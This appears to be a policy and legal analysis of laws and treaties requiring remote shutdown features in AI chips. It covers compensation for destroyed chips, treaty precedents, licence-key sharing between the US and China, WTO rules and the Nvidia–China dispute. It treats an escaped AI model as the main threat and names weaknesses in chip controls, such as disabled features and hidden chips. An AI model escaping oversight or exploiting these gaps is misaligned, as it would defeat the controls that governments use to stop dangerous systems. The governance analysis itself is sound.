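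Some owners sued for compensation and lost in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The appeals court reasoned that Congress had banned private possession of new machine guns in 1986 and had let the bureau interpret the ban. Owners therefore never had a secure right to keep a device that the bureau might validly find to be a machine gun. This ground was narrower than the lower court's, which relied on the police power more broadly.

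In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding six to three that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun because it does not fire more than one shot automatically by a single function of the trigger. The decision concerned the meaning of the statute, not compensation, but it removed the basis of *McCutchen* five years after owners had destroyed their devices.

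A legislature that wants chips destroyed should say so in the statute and not leave an agency to find the power in an older law. *McCutchen* gives little help with existing stock, because no earlier federal ban limits ownership of AI chips. It is more useful for chips that people buy after the law passes but before the requirement takes effect. In the invented country, people would buy about 900,000 chips during this 30-month wait. A court would have less sympathy for these buyers if the statute had warned them that they might later lose their chips without compensation.

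### European and Indian limits

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property in most European countries, including the United Kingdom. A state that deprives someone of their property must normally pay them an amount reasonably related to its value. The state does not always have to pay when it controls how people use their property, but the measure must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

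The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes treated the destruction of property as control of its use rather than deprivation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), British authorities had destroyed copies of a schoolbook after a court found it obscene. The European Court accepted that states may forfeit and destroy items whose use a court has lawfully found to be illicit and dangerous. It applied the rules on control of use again in *AGOSI v. United Kingdom* (1986). A German company had sold gold coins to two men who paid with a worthless cheque and then tried to smuggle the coins into Britain. The European Court held that customs could keep the coins, but that the procedure had to take reasonable account of the company's own conduct.

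The European Union's Court of Justice decided a case similar to the cedar case in *Booker Aquaculture* (2003). Scottish fish farmers had to destroy diseased stock without compensation. The court found no breach of their property rights, because the measures were urgent and disease is a normal risk of fish farming. It would be much harder to argue that destruction is a normal risk of owning a lawful chip.

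Some European governments compensate owners even where the law may not require it. The United Kingdom did so when it banned most handguns in 1997. The European Court of Human Rights later rejected a dealer's complaint about lost business, which suggests that a state can pay for the objects it bans without also paying for future profits.

Article 300A of India's constitution provides only that nobody may lose property except by authority of law. But in *K.T. Plantation v. State of Karnataka* (2011), the Supreme Court of India inferred from this a right to claim compensation and said that the state must justify paying little or nothing. An owner would therefore have a reasonable claim for a chip that was lawful when bought, but a much weaker one for goods imported without permission.

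### Three chips

The table gives the likely result if a government destroys a chip without paying, after a fair hearing and under a clear statute.

| Chip | United States | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported after the ban | Would probably stand | Would probably stand | Would probably stand |
| Compliant, but its owner disabled the feature | Would probably stand | Would probably stand if the owner was to blame | Would probably stand |
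| Bought lawfully before the ban | Could go either way | Would probably fail | Would need a strong justification |

The imported chip is the easiest case, because nobody ever had the right to bring it into the country. It is in the same position as an unregistered machine gun or a counterfeit watch. A university that unknowingly bought such a chip from a dealer would deserve more sympathy than the dealer, and a European court would have to consider the university's good faith. The university could still lose the chip, but the statute should help it recover its money from the seller.

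A device whose shutdown feature has been disabled is like a sawn-off shotgun, which was legal when sold but became unlawful when its owner shortened the barrel without permission. In the United States, the main limit on seizing such devices is the ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man failed to report $357,144 in lawful cash that he was taking abroad, and the Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate. Taking a $30,000 chip because its owner deliberately disabled its shutdown feature is easier to defend, because the law treats the chip itself as dangerous. Taking a whole data centre because of ten altered chips would probably be excessive. If an employee or a hacker disabled the feature without the owner's knowledge, the owner should have a chance to restore it.

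Destruction without compensation is hardest to justify for chips bought before the ban. American judges could follow *Miller* and *Maryland Shall Issue* and allow it, or they could find the destruction of thousands of valuable, lawful machines too similar to *Horne* and require compensation. The government would have a stronger case if owners could first choose to install new firmware, move the chips to a supervised site or sell them abroad with approval. In Europe, courts would probably reject destruction without compensation, mainly because the state would struggle to explain why it had not used these milder options.

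A long transition would reduce owners' losses, but an escaped model could use the chips in the meantime. Paying owners the resale price would usually be better than waiting or going to court, since a lawsuit could leave the chips running, or losing value in a warehouse, for years.

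## Drafting the international agreement

A country that destroys its own non-compliant hardware is still exposed to AI systems running on chips abroad. An international agreement could extend the same rules to other countries, but it would normally bind only governments, and national law would have to bind chip owners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty as domestic law only if the treaty's own terms give it that effect or Congress passes a statute. Courts in some countries, such as the Netherlands, apply certain treaty articles directly, but even there national legislation would have to set the penalties, establish licensing offices and provide rights of appeal.

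The main promise in the agreement would therefore be that each state that joins will pass a law requiring the shutdown feature. Passing such a law takes time. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. A treaty that expects action within a few months should require each state to have its law ready before it joins.

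### Three precedents

The closest precedent is the UN Firearms Protocol, which the General Assembly adopted in 2001 and took effect in 2005. Under Article 8, parties must make manufacturers mark each gun with the maker's name, the place of manufacture and a serial number, or an equivalent code. Article 3 classes a gun made without this marking as illicitly manufactured, and Article 6 requires parties to seize and destroy such guns unless they officially authorise another use. Article 5 makes it a crime to remove or alter the marking. A chip treaty could use the same structure, with the shutdown feature in place of the marking. A chip made without the feature would count as illicitly manufactured, and disabling the feature would be a crime.

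The protocol is a weaker model for existing devices and for transfers involving states. It does not require parties to destroy guns that people lawfully made and bought before it took effect. It also excludes transactions between states, as well as state transfers where applying it would interfere with national security. More than 120 states have joined, but the United States has not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, covers weapons that governments own. A country that joins must declare its stocks within 30 days and destroy them under international supervision. The original members had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them by April 2007. The convention allowed extensions of up to five years.

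India finished destroying its chemical weapons in March 2009, a month before its extended deadline. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock by then but did not finish until July 2023, partly because people living near the last two sites opposed incineration. That completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes the parties had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

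Chips are much easier to destroy than nerve agents, so a chip treaty could have a shorter timetable than the convention. It would also need a shorter one, because the hypothetical country with 200,000 old chips would still have 110,000 after seven years on the convention's schedule, enough to run 6,875 copies of a terabyte-sized model.

Article VII of the convention requires each party to extend the prohibitions to people and companies through criminal law and to set up a national authority. Dozens of parties still lacked complete legislation more than 20 years after the convention took effect. A chip treaty would probably face similar delays in countries that have few accelerators and more urgent problems.

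The UN Security Council can require states to pass laws even if they never sign a treaty. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members had six months to submit a first report. Nearly all have now submitted one, but many were years late, and a report does not prove that a country enforces its laws.

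A similar Security Council resolution could require every UN member to ban chips without a shutdown feature. This would be faster than waiting for each country to ratify a treaty, though some governments objected in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom could each veto the resolution, so it could extend an agreement between the leading AI powers to other countries but could not replace one.

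### What the AI drafts would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early treaty text that does not require a shutdown feature in devices. It would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, which would now include many existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by the middle of 2025, though they measure operations slightly differently. States would also report their large concentrations of hardware and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run.

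Their own draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, would let people keep using those models. It relies mainly on supervision. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of its chips. Each party would also have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, as the first two members of the governing council, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

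The draft mentions a shutdown feature only as an option. Its list of possible ways to check how chips are used includes "remote deactivation capabilities", which the council could use to disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify. But the council can decide this only by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, each block the shutdown of its own chips, which no other party could do.

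MIRI's *Summary*, a short 2026 version of the draft agreement, does not mention remote deactivation, but it requires a facility to close if inspectors cannot verify what the facility is doing. The full draft has the same rule, and requires the chips to be switched off and inspectors or another approved method to confirm that they stay off. This achieves much of what a shutdown feature would, but only at facilities that inspectors can enter.

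Scher and colleagues do not require states to destroy all existing chips, though they think this is the only alternative to gathering chips in declared facilities that is feasible with today's technology. If states destroyed the chips and shut down the supply chain, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They decided that this extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. Under their draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. To guard against false reports of destruction, no party may destroy chips without oversight.

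Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rules on gathering chips but a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and all parties to the treaty would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China. The draft lists controls built into chips as a possible monitoring method, but doesn't list remote deactivation.

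*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring the feature. Under its proposed "Compute Pause Button", chips would run on usage licences, and a national regulator or treaty body would decide whether to renew them. It could refuse if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. According to the paper, manufacturers would probably need a legal or treaty mandate to build this in. The paper describes the controls but contains no treaty text, so it leaves open who would have authority over the licences.

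Aarne and Petrie (2025) give that question more attention in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study the sealed guarantee processors described earlier and compare agreements in which chips provide proof of how their owners use them with agreements in which chips enforce shared rules. Either kind of agreement could also include expiring licences.

| Draft or proposal | Does it require a shutdown feature? | Main method |
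|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No | A ban on large models, with self-reported hardware |
| Scher and colleagues | No, but the council could choose one | Supervised facilities |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | No | Supervised facilities under a larger council |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Licences, computing limits and chip tracking |
| Aarne and Petrie | Only in some versions | Proof of how owners use their chips |

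MIRI's reliance on supervision makes sense for an agreement that states might need soon, because inspectors can start work before anyone has built a secure shutdown feature. Supervision is less useful against hidden chips. A treaty could begin with supervision and require the feature once a design passes its tests.

### Who could stop whose chips

The hardest article to negotiate would be the one on who holds the shutdown keys. Neither China nor the United States will want the other to be able to switch off the computers that run its banks, laboratories and weapons research. No major arms-control treaty appears to have given one state the ability to shut down its rival's equipment remotely.

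Suppose that the United States, China and India all use chips with expiring licences. This table shows who could stop the chips in each country by refusing to sign new licences.

| Rule for a valid licence | Chips in the United States | Chips in China | Chips in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state signs for its own chips | United States | China | India |
| The United States and China must both sign | Either one | Either one | Either one |
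| The United States or China may sign | Only both together | Only both together | Only both together |
| Any three of the United States, China, India, France and Brazil must sign | Any three of the five | Any three of the five | Any three of the five |

Separate national keys are the easiest option for governments to accept. If an American model escaped to a Chinese data centre, the United States would have to ask China to stop the chips. China would usually have good reason to agree, because the model would be running on its territory. But separate keys would not stop a government from secretly breaking the treaty, because it would sign licences for its own project.

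If both states must sign each licence, Washington can stop a suspicious data centre in China by refusing to sign, without Beijing's help. But Beijing could respond by refusing licences for American chips. If licences lasted three days and Beijing responded a day later, both countries could lose the use of all their covered chips within four days of the first refusal. Aarne and Petrie call this type of mutual veto the simplest to build. They expect states to use it mainly in bargaining, where a country falling behind in AI could persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

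The veto could also reward a surprise attack. Suppose licences last 30 days, and the United States renews all of its own on Monday, then refuses China's on Tuesday. If Chinese renewal dates are spread evenly, half of China's chips will stop within 15 days, while America's will run for another 29. A treaty with a mutual veto should therefore ban early renewal and make equal shares of each side's licences expire on the same dates.

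Under the third rule, one state's signature is enough to keep a device running, so every state that can sign must agree to a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as protection against abuse. It would reassure India, because neither the United States nor China could shut down its devices alone. But it would weaken each state's control over its own companies. If the United States refused a licence to an American company, China could issue one, and the American government would have to send the police to unplug the machines.

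Sharing the shutdown power among five states avoids giving it to one rival, but some of those states could act together against another. China, India and Brazil could together stop every covered chip in the United States. The US government would probably not agree to that, and China would object just as strongly to a group in which American allies had three votes.

Separate national keys are the best starting point because states might accept them. Their main weakness is what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government could report 5,000 chips as lost, move them to a secret site and license them itself.

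The agreement could require every chip to have two permissions: a short-term licence from the state that owns it and a one-year certificate signed by both rival states. One-twelfth of each state's certificates would expire on the same day each month. Neither state would sign certificates for chips that the other had reported missing, so those chips would stop working within a year. If one state refused to sign any new certificates for its rival's chips, the rival would lose about 8% of them each month and could respond in the same way. Neither state could suddenly shut down the other's chips, and both would have months to negotiate.

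This arrangement would be far too slow to stop an escaped model, so the parties would still depend on the national keys for that. It would also need chips that nobody has built yet, and a government might reject even a slow veto over its economy. In that case, the treaty would have to rely on national keys and inspections.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking down if the processors' outputs differ. They hope that adding the second processor would raise the cost only modestly, perhaps from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. This design protects against a processor that secretly allows forbidden work, but either bloc might be able to stop the device by changing its own processor's output, which would give each side the veto that separate keys were meant to avoid. Jointly designing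 a single processor would take longer but avoid this problem.

### Whether the parties would stay

A shared system is useful only if states expect to gain more by staying than by leaving. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs. They conclude that even a 10% chance of catastrophe could keep both in the agreement if each values winning about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and the first to leave has at most a 75% chance of winning.

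A simple version of the calculation gives almost the same answer. Let the present balance be worth 1 and winning be worth 1.5, and let both losing and catastrophe be worth nothing. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe in a race, leaving first is worth:

(1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − *c*)

This is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11%. But if a government values winning twice as much as the present balance, staying is better only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 33%. A treaty is therefore most likely to last if governments fear the race and do not expect victory to be worth much more than peace.

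Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only proved how their owners use them than if chips enforced the rules themselves. With proof alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own limits immediately. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest state may remain bound by them while its rival evades them and gains an advantage, and the rival could refuse to sign any change. This is an argument against giving a rival a permanent say over what chips may do. It applies less to separate national keys, because each state could keep licensing its own chips if the agreement collapsed.

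### Articles for a chip treaty

The time limits in this table are starting points for negotiation.

| Article | Possible rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered devices | All chips above a stated performance line, whoever owns them | Firearms Protocol, but without its exclusions for states |
| Technical annex | Changes take effect after 90 days unless a party objects, in which case the parties vote | Chemical Weapons Convention |
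| Duty to legislate | Each state passes its law and names an authority before joining | Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 |
| Keys | Each state licenses its own chips, and both rivals sign yearly certificates if they can agree to | None |
| Declaration of stocks | A full register within 120 days, updated every 90 days | MIRI's draft |
| Destruction | Half of the chips that nobody can update or supervise within six months, and the rest within a year | Chemical Weapons Convention, with a shorter timetable |
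| Inspection | A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Disputes | The accused state replies within five days and has no vote on the finding | MIRI's draft, with a different voting rule |
| Entry into force | The United States, China and any ten other states have joined | None |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, with the state's chips under supervision until it leaves | MIRI's draft |

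The agreement has to cover military chips, or each side will suspect that the other is running a forbidden project in a military data centre. MIRI's draft covers them but gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. A shutdown treaty could do the same and let the armed forces hold the keys to their own chips, although this would make secret violations easier.

The technical annex would contain the performance line, the required time to halt and the tests for tampering. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used its simpler procedure for technical changes to add this family of chemicals to the convention's lists. They agreed to the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the hardware needed to train a given model shrinks threefold each year, the rate used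 earlier, it would shrink by a factor of about 12 in that time.

Details in the annex could become outdated even faster. MIRI's draft uses the speed of the links between machines to help decide which chips form a cluster, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained a model over links with about a hundredth of the usual capacity. The annex therefore needs a procedure for emergency changes, like the temporary ones that MIRI's draft allows. But the parties should have a say before a change becomes permanent. Under MIRI's draft, the council can amend the agreement by consensus and other states can only make recommendations, so India could be bound by a rule that only the United States and China had approved.

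Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most existing data-centre chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own them and keep records for export controls. They acknowledge that it could not rule out a secret government data centre. Scher and colleagues consider registering the largest sites first, for example those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This would match the work to the number of inspectors available but give states more time to hide smaller groups of chips.

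The destruction article should set each stage's target as a percentage of each state's old chips. If one state has five million old chips and its rival has one million, destroying 20% of each stock leaves the ratio unchanged, while destroying 200,000 chips each would remove 20% of the smaller state's chips and only 4% of the larger one's. Both sides should complete each stage before either starts the next, so that neither gives up most of its chips while the other waits.

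MIRI's draft agreement requires the whole council to agree to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Since China and the United States would both be on the council, each could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours. Even so, no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a rule that makes inspections harder to block does not guarantee that states will request them.

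Under MIRI's draft, the council decides whether a state has violated the agreement, and the accused state may be a council member. A panel that excludes the accused state should decide instead. The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both response times are too slow for an escaped model. A separate emergency clause could require the national authority to respond within two hours by either stopping the named chips or explaining why it has not.

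The entry-into-force rule should require ratification by the states that matter most without giving too many others a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needed ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect, because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Miotti would instead let the treaty take effect after any two states had ratified, so two countries without a large data centre could bring it into force.

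Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member and is claimed by China. Scher and colleagues point to an existing arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about chips and require the shutdown feature in its own law. China would have to accept the arrangement without treating it as recognition of Taiwan as a state.

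Withdrawal is hard to prevent. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice, and Miotti proposes six months. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, but it may refuse.

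Scher and colleagues describe stronger methods but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that permanently shut down each other's clusters, put important data centres in third countries, or make chips that run only with permission from several parties. Yearly certificates are a milder form of the last method. If a state gave 12 months' notice of withdrawal, its last certificate would expire at about the time it left, so its old chips would stop working even if it refused to hand them over. It could still replace them if it had its own chip factories, and China's are improving.

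### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

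The announced measures deal with communication and do not commit either country to require a shutdown feature, share keys, declare its chips or destroy any of them. MIRI describes a staged path to an agreement. The second stage includes secure channels between senior officials, regular disclosures about hardware and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on limits that each side can verify come later.

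The incident channel could still help prepare for a shutdown treaty before anyone drafts one. Each government could tell the other which office to call if a dangerous AI system is running in its territory, and how quickly that office can have a data centre switched off. They could then test these arrangements with a planned drill at one site in each country, without having to give each other a key.

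## Resolving conflicts with trade rules and other countries' laws

A country can require the shutdown feature without waiting for a treaty. Other governments may then complain that the law breaks trade rules, or may forbid the same feature at home. The amount of conflict depends on the law's scope.

### How far one country's rule can reach

A government has the clearest authority over its own market. It can ban the sale of chips without a shutdown feature, and if its market is large, foreign makers have a good reason to comply. It can also control exports, though this matters mainly for the few places that design or make advanced chips.

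The United States goes further and regulates some foreign goods because their makers used American technology. Its "foreign direct product rule" works in steps. Suppose that a French company designs an accelerator with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a company in China orders it:

1. The chip is on the US control list because its TPP is above 4,800.
2. The designers used controlled American software, or TSMC's factory relies on major equipment derived from American technology. At least one of these is true of nearly every advanced chip.
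3. China is one of the destinations the rule covers.
4. The seller therefore needs a US licence, even though the chip never enters the United States and no American company sells it.

If the buyer were in France, the third condition would not be met and the seller would not need a licence. A shutdown law could require the shutdown feature for every licence, but to cover chips everywhere it would have to extend the licensing rule to sales between US allies.

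The rule is powerful because chip factories depend on American suppliers. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites research on how the United States used the rule against Huawei in August 2020. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei, which badly disrupted its supplies. But the rule also gave China a reason to build factories that Washington could not control. Six years later, Huawei is selling AI chips in large numbers, most of them made by China's SMIC.

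In November 2026, the United States extended its controls to how foreign data centres use American chips. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a limit equal to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres that already do this have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get approval, NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry would probably object even more strongly to a rule that let Washington shut the chips down.

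### An import ban under world trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can challenge each other's import bans. China, the European Union, Taiwan and the United States are all members. A shutdown law raises four questions under the most relevant treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

**Is the law a technical regulation?** A technical regulation is a binding rule on the characteristics of an identifiable group of products. A requirement that accelerators stop working when their licence expires clearly qualifies, but a rule on who may issue the licence might not. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU's ban on seal products was not a technical regulation, largely because its exceptions depended on who had hunted the seals and why. A country that objected to an American monopoly on issuing licences might therefore have to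 rely on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods.

Trade rules require countries to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the United States lost because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mainly from Indonesia, but still allowed menthol ones, which were mainly American. A chip law could fail in the same way if its performance threshold were set just above a popular domestic chip, or if it exempted older models that only domestic companies sold. Accepting tests only from domestic laboratories would also invite a complaint.

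Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the law must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. National security and the protection of human life both count as legitimate aims. A WTO panel would consider how much the shutdown feature contributes to them, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences would be without it. The panel would then compare the law with milder alternatives. Honduras and the Dominican Republic argued that Australia could have reduced smoking by raising taxes or the purchase age instead of requiring plain cigarette packets, but they lost their appeal in 2020.

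A country challenging a chip law would probably propose inspecting data centres instead. The defending government could answer that inspectors would miss chips they do not know about, and that an expiring licence would stop those chips too. The government would have more trouble showing that the shutdown feature works, because nobody has built one that a determined owner could not bypass.

Disagreement among experts about the danger of AI would not necessarily defeat the law. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), a case about health under the GATT, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. Several prominent AI researchers fear a catastrophe, but evidence that AI is dangerous would not show that a shutdown feature reduces the danger.

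**Did the government notify other members?** If no international standard exists and the rule may significantly affect trade, the government must notify the WTO while it can still change the draft. Members usually get at least 60 days to comment. Makers should then normally have at least six months between the rule's publication and the date it takes effect. The United States allowed only three months for its cigarette ban and lost on that point as well. A 30-month wait would easily comply. In a safety or security emergency, a government can skip the advance notice, but it must notify the other members as soon as it adopts the rule.

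### The security exception

A government that expects to lose on these questions may claim that the ban protects its national security. Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The text of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has no matching exception, so it is unclear whether the defence would work against a claim under it.

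*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on the security exception. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia argued that it alone could decide what its security required. The panel disagreed and examined for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that the conflict between the two countries was one. It then ruled for Russia after asking only whether Russia had stated its security interests in good faith and whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them.

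*US – Origin Marking* (2022) shows how hard it is to use the exception without an armed conflict. After China tightened its control over Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required Hong Kong's goods to carry a "China" label. The panel held that an emergency must involve a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. American concern about human rights in Hong Kong had not led to such a breakdown, and the two sides still traded and cooperated in many areas.

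Fear of an escaped AI model would probably fail this test too, because the danger would come from a machine rather than from relations with another state. Tension between the United States and China is a better argument, but the two governments were still holding summits in late 2026. If one government blamed another for an AI attack, the situation could quickly meet the test. The exception also covers trade in goods that supply armed forces, which might justify a ban on some military chips but hardly on every accelerator.

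A ruling against the United States might have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can still file an appeal, as the United States did after *Origin Marking*, and the ruling is not binding while the appeal is pending. Dozens of WTO members, including China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States and India have not. China could therefore win a binding ruling against an EU chip law, but it would be more likely to respond to an American law with tariffs or limits on mineral exports.

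Drafters should still follow the four rules, because allies are more likely to copy a law that treats their companies fairly. The law will not become a shared standard if only the country that wrote it can defend it.

### Nvidia and China

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal their location or be remotely disabled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia denied its chips have kill switches or backdoors and argued that both are bad ideas. No public evidence shows that the H20 contained either.

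The accusation came weeks after Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume. Nvidia later agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the chip, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025). In September, Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, and a day later Huawei announced plans for faster chips, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

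In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. His administration capped shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the number sold to US customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The US testing requirement may not reassure a buyer who suspects American tampering.

The two governments then gave buyers contradictory orders. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a report that US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only in China, while Beijing told them to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations.

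By November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in its third quarter, but said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

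Fear of a kill switch may not have caused the import limits. China's government also wants to depend less on American technology and to help its own chipmakers, and an alleged backdoor is a convenient argument for both. But if an unproven allegation could cause this much trouble, a switch that US law openly required would probably shut Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market, at least if the US government controlled the switch.

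### What Chinese law would forbid

No Chinese law appears to mention shutdown features in AI chips, but several general rules could apply to them. The Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers from installing malicious programs in network products and requires the products to meet compulsory national standards. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, must submit for review any purchases that may affect national security. Under the 2022 review rules, officials must consider whether someone could use a product to take control of infrastructure or disrupt it, and whether politics could interrupt its supply. A chip that stops when a foreign agency withholds a licence would do badly on both points.

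In May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration used such a review to stop operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory-chip company, and published little of its evidence. A private company that trains chatbots might be freer to buy a foreign-controlled chip, though officials could still informally discourage the purchase.

Using the shutdown feature could be illegal even in countries where selling it is legal. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measures could be breaking the 2021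 law. If a US authoriser refused licences to a Chinese bank, Nvidia could be penalised in the US for renewing them and sued in China for cutting the bank off.

The United States treats Chinese technology in much the same way. A rule it adopted in January 2025 bans the sale of internet-connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027, partly because a foreign government might manipulate the cars remotely. The US government would be very unlikely to accept accelerators that needed a licence from the Chinese government.

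A shutdown feature that one country requires may be illegal in another, mostly because of who controls it. The same feature might be lawful in both if each country held the shutdown key for the chips in its own territory.

### Ways out of the conflict

This table shows how four solutions might work for a chip that a company wants to sell in both the United States and China.

| Solution | What the company sells in China | Would China probably allow it? |
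|---|---|---|
| Different chips | A separate model without the American feature | Yes |
| National keys | The same design, with a Chinese key | Yes, if it can inspect the design |
| Mutual recognition | A chip certified by a laboratory both countries accept | Only if China also controls the key |
| Neutral authoriser | The same design, with licences from an outside body | Probably not for critical infrastructure |

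Chipmakers could sell different chips in different countries, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 for China because of export controls. However, a version without the shutdown feature would defeat the purpose of the law, because an escaped AI model could run on it. A separate version could also be expensive. CSIS cites projections of more than $700 million to design an advanced AI chip. Spread over 678,000 chips, the number Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026, that is about $1,030 per chip. For a country that buys 20,000, it is $35,000 per chip, more than the price of an H100. Modifying an existing design should cost much less, but small countries would still have to take whatever version the large markets chose.

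**National keys.** Giving each country its own key avoids most of this cost, because the circuits stay the same. But the public key in Petrie's design is permanent, so a company in India that bought used chips from Brazil would depend on Brazilian licences for as long as it owned the chips. The law should require a way to change the key that needs signatures from both the old and new authorisers, so that a thief cannot change it alone. Buyers would also need to check that the factory had not added a second key for its own government.

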